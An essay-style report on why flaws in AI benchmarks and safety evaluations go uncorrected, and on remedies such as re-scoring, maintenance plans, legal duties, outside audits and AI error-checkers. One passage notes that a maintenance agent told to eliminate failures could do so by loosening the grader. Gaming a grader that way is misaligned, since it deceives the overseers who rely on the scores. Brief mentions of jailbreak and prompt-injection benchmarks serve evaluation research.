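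### Letting an AI agent do the upkeep

If maintainers leave flaws uncorrected because they lack time, AI agents could help. *SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares nine programs for running language models on Apple computers, and an agent does much of the routine work. The team aims to publish a checked set of results every two weeks. The agent, Claude Code, installs updates, runs the tests and proposes repairs, which human maintainers review before they rerun the official results. It may edit the settings for each model and the code that connects the benchmark to each program, but not the test prompts, the scoring or anything else.

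In April 2026, an update to a shared software library broke three of the programs at once, a clear case of drift. The agent got two of them working again within the same cycle by pinning one program's version and installing the fixes available for the others. It also traced a fault in the benchmark's own setup, which had loaded a model without the markers that separate conversation turns, so the scoring software could not read about 92% of the answers to a classification task. Loading the model another way solved the problem.

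Zhang and colleagues do not report how much time the agent saved, and they say that their five early runs "do not establish a sustained publication cadence". The agent probably reduces the work of upkeep, but it can't repair the mistakes that matter most in safety tests. About half of the safety problems found in the automated audit of 168 benchmarks concerned grading, which this agent isn't allowed to change. The restriction is sensible, because an agent told to get rid of failures could do so by loosening the grader. People still have to repair the scoring, and they may choose not to. For example, SiliconBench's scoring software counts some legitimate tool calls as failures because they contain no ordinary text. The team discloses this and explains that the affected program also has a real failure under heavy load, but leaves the count unchanged.

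AI has had a similarly uneven effect on living reviews. Natarajan and colleagues cite a survey of 24 studies that used 34 AI or partly automated tools. Most of the tools extracted data or assessed study quality, and only one helped publish an update.

### Comparing scores from different versions

Every correction that changes scores makes old and new results harder to compare. Suppose version 1 of a safety test contains 500 harmful requests, and a fault makes the grader mark every answer to 100 of them as safe. Version 2 fixes the fault. The leaderboard lists model A with 80 harmful answers (16%) on version 1 and the newer model B with 18% on version 2.

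Model A looks safer, but the old grader could not have caught any harmful answers it gave to the 100 faulty requests. Model A's rate on version 2 could be anywhere from 16%, if none of those 100 answers were harmful, to 36%, if all of them were. The table shows two possibilities, assuming that 18 of model B's 90 harmful answers were to the faulty requests.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
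| A, with 20 harmful answers to the faulty requests | 16% | 20% |
| A, with 4 harmful answers to the faulty requests | 16% | 16.8% |
| B | 14.4% | 18% |

Rerunning model A on version 2 would settle the matter, if the model is still available and the authors can afford it. When only the grader has changed, the authors don't need the model. *DeepFact* recommends re-scoring archived outputs, which here would mean grading 100 saved answers again. That is the best remedy, but it is possible only if the authors kept every response from the start.

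They could instead run model B on version 1 and report both scores, much as Buchanan and colleagues did for Terminal-Bench. This works even if model A no longer exists, provided that version 1 still runs. Version 1 would put model B ahead, at 14.4% against model A's 16%. The two scores would be comparable, but the ranking could still be wrong. It is right if model A gave 20 harmful answers to the faulty requests, but wrong if it gave four, because the fault would then have hidden 18 of model B's harmful answers and only four of model A's.

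The authors could also freeze a reference set, a group of tasks that no release may change, and compare models only on that. The 400 sound requests could form this set, giving rates of 20% for model A and 18% for model B. The authors would need no new runs if they had kept the result for each request. But this comparison leaves out the other 100 requests, so it too gives the wrong order if model A handled those unusually well. A fixed set also gets easier over time if companies train on it.

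Authors should re-score saved responses if they can, and otherwise use a reference set. If neither is possible, they should keep two separate rankings. *RealVuln* (2026), which presents a benchmark for tools that find security holes in code, ties each score to a named version and shows results from older versions alongside.

### Silent edits in a living format

A format that makes editing easy could also encourage silent edits. Someone who can change a web page in a minute may not stop to explain the change, and readers may miss the one update in dozens that reverses a result. In four of the 12 living COVID-19 reviews with an update, even Cochrane's authors did not say whether the conclusions had changed.

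Public versions make a silent edit riskier for the author, because anyone can catch it by comparing the old version with the new, but someone has to make the comparison. *RealVuln* partly automates it by computing each version's identifier from the answer key, the code under test and the prompts. If a maintainer changes a single label, the identifier changes. But the scoring program isn't among those inputs, so a maintainer might be able to alter it without changing the identifier. Users also can't tell from a new identifier what changed or why.

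Benchmark developers could borrow a format for their change logs from medicine. *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) sets out a reporting standard under which each version carries its number in the title and cites the previous version. Authors describe changes to the methods and changes to the results separately, and say so if there are none. A benchmark's log could do the same and add a heading for mistakes, with the old and new scores under it. METR's one-line entry about its regularization mistake would not have met that standard, but the note it published 17 days later would have.

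## Could maintenance be promised in advance, or required?

A living format gives authors a place for corrections but doesn't oblige them to make any. Registered maintenance would add that obligation through a public commitment, made at or before publication, that states who will maintain an evaluation, for how long and under what rules. No existing scheme seems to go by that name, but researchers have proposed most of its parts.

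*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) recommends a Dataset Maintenance Plan, modelled on those software engineers write. It would cover "corrective" maintenance, which fixes errors, and "adaptive" maintenance, which keeps a dataset useful as conditions change. These correspond roughly to flaws and drift. *Deprecating Benchmarks* recommends a retirement plan that includes how developers will archive their data and code, and asks them to name a contact person. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, awards two points for a clear update plan, one for a vague intention and none for no plan. It separately scores whether the developers have named someone responsible for the long term.

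### The model of the registered report

Some scientific journals already make a bargain of this kind with authors. In a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods before they collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow it. They then have little reason to hunt for an exciting result.

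A maintenance commitment would also benefit from being made early. An author who promises in January to announce every scoring error doesn't yet know that an error found in June will reverse the main result. After finding it, the author would have a reason to prefer a silent edit.

The bargain is harder to enforce, though. Before a journal publishes the results, it can check that researchers followed their plan, but a conference that accepts a benchmark in return for a promise of three years of upkeep gives the reward before any upkeep is done. The conference could keep some leverage by awarding a badge that authors must renew each year, or a funder could hold back the last part of a grant.

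### A worked commitment

Suppose a university laboratory publishes a safety benchmark of 1,000 harmful requests. Its commitment might look like this:

| Subject | What the laboratory promises |
|---|---|
| Maintainer | One named researcher and a named deputy |
| Funded period | Three years, with money for upkeep and for two full reruns |
| Reports of flaws | A reply within 7 days, and a public decision with reasons within 30 |
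| Warnings | A notice on the front page and leaderboard within 2 days of confirming a flaw that could change a score |
| Re-scoring | New scores from saved responses after every repair to the grader |
| Reruns | A rerun of all available models if more than 2% of the requests themselves were faulty |
| Successor | A replacement within 60 days if both maintainers leave |
| Retirement | An "unmaintained" label when the period ends or no successor appears, with every version archived |

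The 2% threshold is easy to apply because maintainers can decide on a rerun without testing anything. Twenty faulty requests out of 1,000 cannot move any model's rate by more than two percentage points. Flaws below the threshold could still make two closely ranked models change places, so the warning covers them too. *DeepFact*'s maintainers use a similar trigger, bringing in human checkers once AI agents have changed about 5% of the benchmark's verdicts.

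The deputy and successor matter because authors move on. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) reports this problem for driving datasets and argues that it is unrealistic to expect the original creators to do all the upkeep. A promise from one doctoral student is therefore much less reliable than a promise from the laboratory.

The earlier model shows why both maintenance funding and the deadline matter. In that model, an author lost 12 units by correcting a flaw, 10 of them in work, and an expected 2 units by staying silent, given a 10% chance of exposure. Suppose a user reports a flaw on an issue page that few people read, so the chance of wider exposure stays at 10%. The funding covers 8 of the 10 units of work, which reduces the loss from correcting the flaw to 4 units. An author who visibly breaks a promise loses 5 units, and a public tracker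 makes it 90% likely that people notice, so the expected loss from silence rises by 4.5 units to 6.5.

| Arrangement | Cost of correcting | Expected cost of silence | Author's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 12 | 2 | Stay silent |
| Funding only | 4 | 2 | Stay silent |
| Tracked promise only | 12 | 6.5 | Stay silent |
| Funding and tracked promise | 4 | 6.5 | Correct |

With these invented numbers, neither measure works alone. Combining them also fails if the author finds the flaw privately, because the deadline doesn't start until someone files a report. The penalty for silence then returns to 2 units. Registered maintenance should help more with flaws that users report than with flaws that only the author knows about.

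### Maintenance plans on paper

The best-known questions about upkeep come from *Datasheets for Datasets*, a questionnaire that Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed to accompany datasets. It asks who will maintain the dataset, how to contact them, whether there is an erratum and whether there will be updates.

Some authors make specific maintenance commitments in advance. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics for wireless engineering, names Xin Li as its main maintainer and lists errata in a change log. Its authors promise at least three years of maintenance from October 2025, with at least one new minor version each year. The benchmark has already reached version 1.1. But the authors promise only to sort through reported problems, and they set no deadline for doing so. They also number corrections as the smallest kind of update, which could hide a large change in scores.

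Other answers are much less detailed. NeurIPS, whose datasets and benchmarks track began in 2021, asked authors for a "hosting, licensing, and maintenance plan". *XFlow* (2023), a benchmark about how things spread through networks, answered, "We will use GitHub and perform our maintenance", without specifying who would do it, for how long or under what rules. According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), the track has steadily tightened its documentation policies but still mainly asks authors to describe their data.

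Maintenance seems to have become less prominent in the track's rules since then. What appears to be an early version of the 2026 hosting guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) listed a maintenance plan among the metadata fields to fill in "where relevant". A fuller version lists the minimum fields that authors must complete, which cover subjects such as bias, social impact and synthetic data but not maintenance. NeurIPS asks in its call for papers that new datasets remain available for the long term, but a dataset can stay online for years with a wrong answer key. NeurIPS also invites audits of existing datasets, so it may reward someone for finding a flaw that it has not asked the original authors to fix.

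The American standards agency NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance for evaluators, called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced the draft in January and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's three sections cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. None of the section headings concerns upkeep after the report is published.

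A few developers decline to promise maintenance. *WingBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents search for better designs, offers no "guaranteed maintenance duration" and warns that future maintainers may lack the computing resources to run its simulations. This is more useful to readers than a one-line promise, because they know they may have to check the benchmark themselves. A conference could require every author to state a maintenance period and accept "none" as an answer. Nobody would have to promise maintenance, and reviewers could take the answer into account.

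### Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals has the most detailed maintenance rules for safety tests. It is a public collection of evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute and two partners founded in 2024, and it includes AgentHarm, the test of harmful multi-step tasks described at the start. Most evaluations in the collection are other researchers' work that volunteers rewrote to run on shared software.

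In autumn 2025, the Inspect Evals maintainers aimed to respond to every bug report within three days, usually with a fix. Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit then managing the collection, estimated in its funding appeal *Inspect Evals* that meeting the team's targets more than 80% of the time required at least 68 hours of engineering work, apparently per week. The team expected to have fewer than 45. It asked for $50,000 to cover the gap and received it.

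With that money, the three-month budget came to £90,000 for more than 90 evaluations, or about £4,000 per evaluation per year. The team also used its time to add evaluations and improve the software, so upkeep alone probably costs less. However, a single laboratory would not get the savings from maintaining many tests together.

There is little evidence on whether the team kept its promise. One contributor reported that the maintainers had reviewed five of his six proposed changes within three business days. But Arcadia Impact collected such statements to support its appeal, and it acknowledged in the same appeal that users considered slow responses a significant problem.

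Much of the maintenance work is checking other people's code. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the team compared each rewritten evaluation with the original results and investigated any difference greater than 5%. Such differences were fairly common because the original authors had not published their exact settings. The team also had to repeat manual tests whenever an evaluation changed. To save money, volunteers often ran only 10–20% of the tasks or stopped at $100, which Abbas et al. acknowledge could miss rare but important cases.

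By 2026 the collection had more than 120 evaluations, and maintaining them all in one package "was not sustainable", according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Since 8 May, authors have kept new evaluations in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals has linked to one fixed version of each in a register. Under the register's rules, the listed maintainers are notified before a new version replaces the old one, but new evaluations no longer have to meet the collection's general quality guidelines to be listed. This returns responsibility for new evaluations to their authors, who may have the least time and money for it.

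The collection's version numbers would have prevented the confusion over VLA-Arena's "non-breaking" bug fix, because the fix would have needed a new one. Under Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, each test has a version such as 2-A. The number goes up whenever a change could make scores incomparable, including a bug fix that affects results, and the letter changes when users have to run the test differently. Either change requires a change log entry.

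Reporting a flaw still doesn't guarantee a repair. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* invites outsiders to submit fixes with tests and tells them to expect a review in a couple of days. But the November release, UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), accepts code only from approved contributors. Everyone else must report the problem and upload logs that demonstrate it. This should keep out bad repairs, but it leaves the maintainers, now at the nonprofit Generality Labs, more of the work.

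### Do authors keep such promises?

Nobody seems to have checked whether benchmark authors follow their maintenance plans. The closest evidence is about the state of published benchmarks, regardless of what their authors promised.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria, three of them about maintenance: whether someone had checked within the past year that the code worked, whether users had a maintained channel for feedback, and whether the developers listed a contact person. The average maintenance score was 9.7 out of 15, just below the 10 that the researchers considered reasonably good. For the 16 benchmarks of foundation models (large general-purpose models), it was 9.1. A benchmark could score well on maintenance despite a known error in its answer key, because none of the three criteria covers whether the developers corrected errors.

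*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks from November 2022 to November 2024, covering hallucination, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and hostile instructions hidden in a model's input. Two researchers followed the installation instructions and tried to run each available repository. Only 39% worked without modification, and newer benchmarks were no better than older ones. Some failed because software they relied on had changed, for instance when OpenAI updated its library and the benchmark's code didn't specify which version to use. Each user then had to improvise a repair, so scores in different papers may not be comparable.

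Chu and colleagues found that benchmark authors changed their code more, and more often, than safety researchers whose comparable papers did not introduce a benchmark. The study did not separate corrections from other changes. Benchmarks with ready-to-run code also attracted more citations, so upkeep may bring some reward, although well-funded teams could be better at both producing such code and attracting citations.

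Related software is often inactive. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) classified only five of 28 repositories as active. The active repositories had more contributors and a median of 16 resolved issues, compared with a median of zero for the inactive ones. An inactive tool may still work, but a user who finds a mistake in it may wait a long time for an answer.

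Testing directly whether maintenance plans affect what authors do would take little work. NeurIPS has published the plans from several years of accepted papers, and many of the benchmarks have public issue pages with dated reports. A researcher could collect the plans that made a specific promise and count how many authors kept it. If authors with specific plans answered reports no faster than authors with vague ones, there would be little reason to require plans.

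### The lesson of clinical trials

Medicine has tried a much stronger version of the promise. Since 2007, American law has required sponsors of certain clinical trials to report their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of finishing the main measurements. A rule that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials this covers and allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the new rule by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and for 2,686 (63.8%) in total. The share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018. The team had earlier found 49.5% compliance with a similar European rule.

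The team estimated that the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but they found no record of any fine or other enforcement action. The agency told them it wanted voluntary compliance.

The deadline had some effect. Sponsors submitted many more results as it approached, and the median trial was only 59 days late. After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had. The most experienced sponsors had nearly 12 times the odds of the least experienced. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. Routine and staff seem to help a lot, which supports placing a maintenance duty on an institution rather than a student. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

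DeVito and colleagues don't show how much the law improved reporting. Earlier studies found lower rates, including 22% in 2012, but they counted trials that the law did not cover.

In one respect, a duty to correct evaluations would be harder to enforce than a duty to report trial results. Anyone can work out from the registry when a trial's results are due, but only the author may know when they discovered a flaw. Starting the deadline from a public bug report avoids this difficulty and would also let others track overdue corrections. For trials, DeVito and colleagues recommend that, in the absence of fines, a public website updated daily name every sponsor with overdue results. A similar tracker for benchmarks could read the dates of reports and replies automatically, though a person would have to judge whether a reply dealt with the problem.

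### What the law requires of AI companies

Two sets of rules come close to requiring companies to correct their safety reports. One is the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which covers the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, such as signs that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. The update must include a change log with the date and the reason.

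This is in effect a duty to send an erratum, mainly to the regulator. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The duty also excludes smaller mistakes. If a grading error had produced a compliance rate of 14% when the true rate was 20%, a company would have to update its report only if its case for releasing the model depended on the difference.

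California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law has no equivalent rule for correcting a mistake in a risk assessment. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest mistake would therefore usually be lawful when published. It is less clear whether a company could lawfully leave the statement on its website after learning that it was wrong.

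SB 53 also penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. If a company wrote into its framework that it would correct errors in its safety reports within 30 days, California's attorney general could presumably enforce that promise. But companies have a reason to leave out a promise they could be penalised for breaking.

Neither set of rules covers a university team or a nonprofit that publishes a benchmark. *Deprecating Benchmarks* proposes an indirect way to deal with their mistakes. The AI Office would keep a list of faulty or outdated benchmarks, and companies selling models in the EU would have to update any reports that relied on them. The duty would fall on companies that can afford to meet it.

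### Would liability produce corrections or silence?

A legal fine for knowingly hiding a flaw should encourage corrections if it makes silence worse for the author than correcting. In the model, when the chance of exposure is 10%, an author who corrects a flaw ends up 10 units worse off than one who stays silent. The fine would therefore have to exceed 100 units, five times the reputational damage from exposure, because the author would pay it only one time in ten. If better detection raised the chance of exposure to 50%, a fine of just over 4 units would be enough.

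If a correction were treated as evidence of a false statement and led to the same fine, a company would always be fined for correcting a mistake but only sometimes for staying silent. Any fine would then make silence more attractive. A law meant to encourage corrections should therefore protect companies that correct a mistake promptly, and penalize only those that knew about it and did nothing. SB 53's exemption for good faith provides some of this protection.

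Companies could also protect themselves by publishing less. A report that calls a risk "low" is much harder to prove wrong than one that gives a compliance rate, a sample size and a grader's error rate. SB 53 asks for summaries, so companies can leave out the details that let outsiders find mistakes. No study seems to have measured whether AI companies have done this.

Clinical trials suggest a partial answer. Sponsors must report their results to the American registry in a standard table, and DeVito and colleagues cite research showing that these entries are often more complete than the matching journal articles. Sponsors are also legally responsible for keeping their entries accurate. A law on AI safety reports could similarly require companies to publish prescribed figures and the version of each test and grader, so they could not escape liability by being vague.

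A legal duty to maintain benchmarks is more likely to deter academics and small nonprofits from publishing, because they can avoid liability altogether by not releasing a benchmark. For them, a funded promise of maintenance, with a public record of unanswered error reports, seems better. Penalties for hiding a known error are easier to justify for companies, which have to publish safety reports anyway, but only if someone enforces them.

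## Can outsiders correct what authors leave uncorrected?

An outsider who finds a mistake in someone else's evaluation usually can't change the original. They can publicise the mistake, or publish a repaired version and hope that people switch to it. Neither step requires the authors' consent or a new law, but somebody has to do the work, and outsiders must be able to see enough of the test to check it.

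### Public audits

After repairing its own benchmark, FrontierMath, Epoch AI has begun to review other people's. In Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) announced the launch of Benchmark Reviews in October and described it as a "consistent source of information on benchmark quality". Users can search Epoch AI's benchmark catalogue by three verdicts: verified, flawed, and not enough information.

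A verdict in a catalogue can reach people who are choosing a test, whereas a bug report may sit in a repository that few of them open. The third verdict could be especially useful because it means an author cannot avoid a review by keeping the tasks and grader secret. However, it will only matter if users treat it as a warning.

It is too early to know whether authors will repair the benchmarks that Epoch AI rates as flawed. They may question its neutrality, since Epoch AI makes competing benchmarks and OpenAI funded one of them, FrontierMath. Detailed evidence for each verdict would help, because authors could then dispute the evidence rather than Epoch AI's motives.

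Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that a leaderboard be trusted only if it has been audited. Each leaderboard would have to show audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Leaderboard operators could then use an outsider's findings even if the benchmark's authors ignored them.

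### Corrected editions

Outsiders can also repair a benchmark and release it under a new name. *SCICODE-VERIFIED* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did this for SciCode, a test of scientific programming. It checked all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which could make the grader reject a correct program. One official answer contained a sign error. Another problem required such exact agreement that ordinary rounding differences made every correct program fail. Recognising 78% of those 192 defects took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics, so proofreading would have missed most of them.

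The team dropped one problem that had no unique answer, repaired the rest and ran twelve models on both editions. The share of individual steps that models solved rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and some models changed places:

| Model | Steps solved, original | Steps solved, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% |

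These four models scored within three points of one another on the original SciCode. On the corrected edition, GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 25 more of the 287 steps than Claude Fable 5. Each figure comes from a single run, so small gaps mean little, but a gap this large suggests that SciCode's flaws probably hid a real difference between models. The repairs to FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench barely changed the rankings.

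None of the four people who made the corrected edition had worked on SciCode. Its public issue tracker already contained reports of similar faults, including official solutions that failed their own tests, so SciCode's authors could have learned of some of them. Hu and colleagues published a record of every change, but they acknowledge that nobody outside their team has validated the repairs.

The original authors can also take part in outsiders' corrections. ELT-Bench tests whether AI agents can collect data from several sources, load it into a central database and turn it into useful tables. Its first author, Tengjun Jin, worked with Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) on *ELT-Bench-Verified*, and the team submitted its repairs to the original repository. Jin had already helped to audit other database benchmarks, so he may have been more receptive than most authors.

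The team examined 81 tasks that an agent had failed and attributed a third of the 660 columns marked wrong to errors in the benchmark. In one, the agent gave a country's growth rate as 0.0441, but the expected answer was 4.41, the same figure as a percentage. In another, the benchmark defined the "most influential user" of a website as anyone with a reputation score of exactly 995, a score that ranked around 306th. After the repairs, the same agent's share of correct tables rose from 22.7% to 32.5%.

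Some mistakes could not be repaired, even with one of the original authors on the team. Three engineers independently worked out answers for 30 columns whose official answers made no sense, but on average two engineers agreed only 58% of the time. The only safe course was to delete those columns.

Outsiders' corrections need checking too, since *ELT-Bench-Verified* also seems to contain a mistake. The team compared the old and new graders with human judgements on 50 columns, including 15 that both graders had marked wrong. People considered seven of those 15 correct, so they agreed with the graders on the other eight, but the paper reports no agreement on any of the 15. If the count of seven is right, the new grader agreed with people on 86% of the whole sample, not the 70% reported.

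### Which edition do people use?

A corrected edition helps only if people switch to it. In July 2026, SciCode made up 8% of the main index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. Using the corrected edition would have raised each of the twelve models' index scores by between two and three points. By late October, Lambert (2026) was discussing a new version of the index in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests for version 5.0.1, and neither edition of SciCode is among them.

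The repair may have come too late. A test on which the best model scores 98% can no longer separate the leading models, even if its answer key is sound. The new index does include Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the test whose maintainers had accepted repairs from outsiders.

SWE-bench Verified, a corrected edition of a programming benchmark, was far more widely used. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company worked with software engineers to review 1,699 problems because some of the original tests rejected correct solutions. The 500 problems they kept became a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI retired the set in February 2026, 18 months after releasing it. OpenAI had re-examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, or at least about 16% of the whole set, still had tests that rejected correct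 solutions.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, and estimates in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Evidently, a corrected edition needs someone to maintain it as much as the original did.

These audits focused on mistakes that lower scores. Zanoli and colleagues examined only tasks that an agent had failed, and OpenAI chose SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. Hu and colleagues covered every SciCode problem, but only eight of the defects they corrected had made the grader too lenient.

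An audit of a safety test also has to look for harmful answers that the grader marked safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful requests, the grader caught 140 harmful answers and missed 60. Checking the 140 would reveal no mistakes. The 60 it missed make up about 7% of the 860 answers it marked safe. An outsider who read 100 of those 860 at random would expect to find seven harmful answers, and would almost certainly find at least one. This would take a day at most, but it is possible only if the authors have published the models' answers.

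### Paying people to find errors

Few people will spend days checking a stranger's work without pay. ERROR, a programme that the University of Bern began funding in 2024, pays them to do it. Under its original terms, a reviewer earned up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking an influential scientific paper and up to 2,500 francs more, depending on how serious the errors were. The paper's authors had to agree to the check and received a smaller fee for cooperating. The first published check found only minor errors.

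The programme started with 250,000 francs for four years, enough for about 70 checks at the maximum rate, so it can do little to raise the average author's chance of having a flaw exposed. The consent rule weakens the programme further, because an author who suspects a serious flaw can refuse a check. The rule has a practical purpose, since reviewers often need the authors' data and explanations.

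A bounty for mistakes in a public benchmark would not need the authors' consent, because anyone can download the tasks and the grader. But a fixed payment for each wrong label would invite thousands of trivial or false reports, especially now that AI can write them. A funder could instead pay according to how much a confirmed repair changes published scores. Someone neutral would have to confirm the repair, since the claimant would profit from exaggerating the flaw and the author might want to play it down.

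### A conference track for refutations

Academics might correct other people's papers in return for a publication instead of money. Schaeffer and colleagues have described how hard it is to correct a machine-learning conference paper. In 2025, they proposed that conferences create a track for "refutations and critiques", where reviewers would judge papers written to challenge earlier ones. As an example, they offered a critique of a paper that ICLR, a leading conference, had selected for an oral presentation.

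The need for a special track is debatable. NeurIPS already invites audits of datasets, and Zanoli and colleagues prepared their paper for the journal that had published ELT-Bench. But they offered a new edition of the benchmark as well as a list of its faults. Ordinary reviewers may be less interested in a paper that shows only that an old result is wrong.

A track would also require reviewers to settle disputes between two teams, and the people who know the original work best are its authors, who have the most to lose. Some researchers might pick easy targets or inflate small mistakes to get a publication. The track would mainly suit mistakes that change a conclusion, because a single wrong answer in a benchmark would still be too small for a conference paper.

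The bigger difficulty is that a published criticism may not lead to a correction. Hardwicke and colleagues found that the journal critiques they studied seldom led to one. A conference could make a correction more likely by linking to each refutation from the original paper's page and asking the paper's authors to reply publicly. Even if the authors corrected nothing, readers would learn of the dispute.

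### How AI changes the cost of finding errors

All these routes become more practical if AI can do most of the checking. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how quickly AI is gaining this ability in economics. They had used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of public policies, far too many to check by hand. Their CRED benchmark tests whether an AI model can find errors of known types in such research.

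The main measure is recall, the share of errors that a model finds. About eighteen months before the study, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had a recall of about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

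The 99% recall applies to papers with one error each, and recall falls when a paper contains several. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, which are captured by precision, the share of reported errors that are real. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott studied precision with an older model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% has no matching precision figure.

Precision matters because most parts of a decent evaluation are sound, so false alarms can outnumber real flaws. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks are flawed, and an AI checker finds nearly all of them but also flags 10% of the sound tasks. It will report about 145 problems, including 95 false alarms, and an expert will have to read every report to find the roughly one third that are real. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the models' own confidence ratings too unreliable to show when a human can skip the check.

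Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Planting an error usually means changing one part of a finished paper, which the rest may then contradict. An author who makes a real mistake often carries it through the data, the analysis and the text, so the paper is consistent. Some real errors leave no sign in the paper. For example, readers of Julia Strand's article on listening could not have seen that her program was delaying the timer. Planted errors also come from a list of known types, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that their list is complete.

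However, AI does find real errors in benchmarks. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of MMLU, a widely used 2020 test of general knowledge. They compared twelve models' answers to 5,406 questions and found 69 disputed ones, of which 63 had a wrong answer key, a precision of 91%. The recall is unknown because this method cannot detect mistakes that the models share with the answer key.

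Shared mistakes are a greater worry in safety testing. If every model misses the same subtle stereotype, their agreement is not evidence that the grader is right. An AI checker is still useful for finding broken code and contradictory instructions, but people have to check the judgements about harm.

### Would authors correct more, or publish less?

In the earlier model, a selfish author with nothing to gain from a correction makes one only if the chance of exposure is above 60%. Cheap AI audits could raise the chance above 60% for a public benchmark. They would also make silent edits riskier, since an AI agent can compare two versions of a grader in minutes.

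But authors can also be exposed for flaws they don't know about, which could deter them from publishing. Suppose a benchmark is worth 6 units to its author and has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the author would lose 20 units if someone exposed the flaw. Before publishing, the author could run an AI check that takes 1 unit and finds 80% of such flaws. Repairing a flaw at that stage takes only 3 units because there are no published scores to redo.

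| Chance of exposure | Checked first? | Expected cost | Net value of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | Yes | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 90% | No | 9 | −3 |
| 90% | Yes | 4 | 2 |

When exposure is unlikely, this author does best to publish without checking. When it is likely, publishing the benchmark is worthwhile only after checking it. Outside audits should therefore discourage publication less if authors can afford the same tools as the auditors. A benchmark worth only 3 units would still go unpublished, though, and the same may be true of some useful small projects.

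Authors could also publish the scores but withhold the tasks, the grader or the models' answers. This makes flaws less likely to be exposed but doesn't fix them. Nobody seems to have measured which response is most common. A researcher could compare how much benchmark authors released before and after AI audits became cheap. But authors also withhold tasks to keep them out of training data, so the cause of any change would be hard to identify.

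### Auditors with access to confidential material

Outsiders can struggle to check evaluations even when the tests are published. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored how fully papers described their evaluation procedures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four on older, simpler tests. None of the eight fully specified the software environment. If two papers give different scores for the same model, an outsider may be unable to tell whether either contains a mistake. Ghaderi scored the papers alone, so the figures are approximate.

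Outsiders cannot begin to correct an evaluation when its test items are secret and its report is redacted. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that some of this information should stay confidential, so independent auditors should inspect it and publish their conclusions. Financial auditors already work this way. For example, an auditor could re-grade a model's saved answers to questions about weapons and publish the corrected rate without revealing the questions.

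The proposal has four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues think the first matches the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline for the most advanced AI systems. At the second, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

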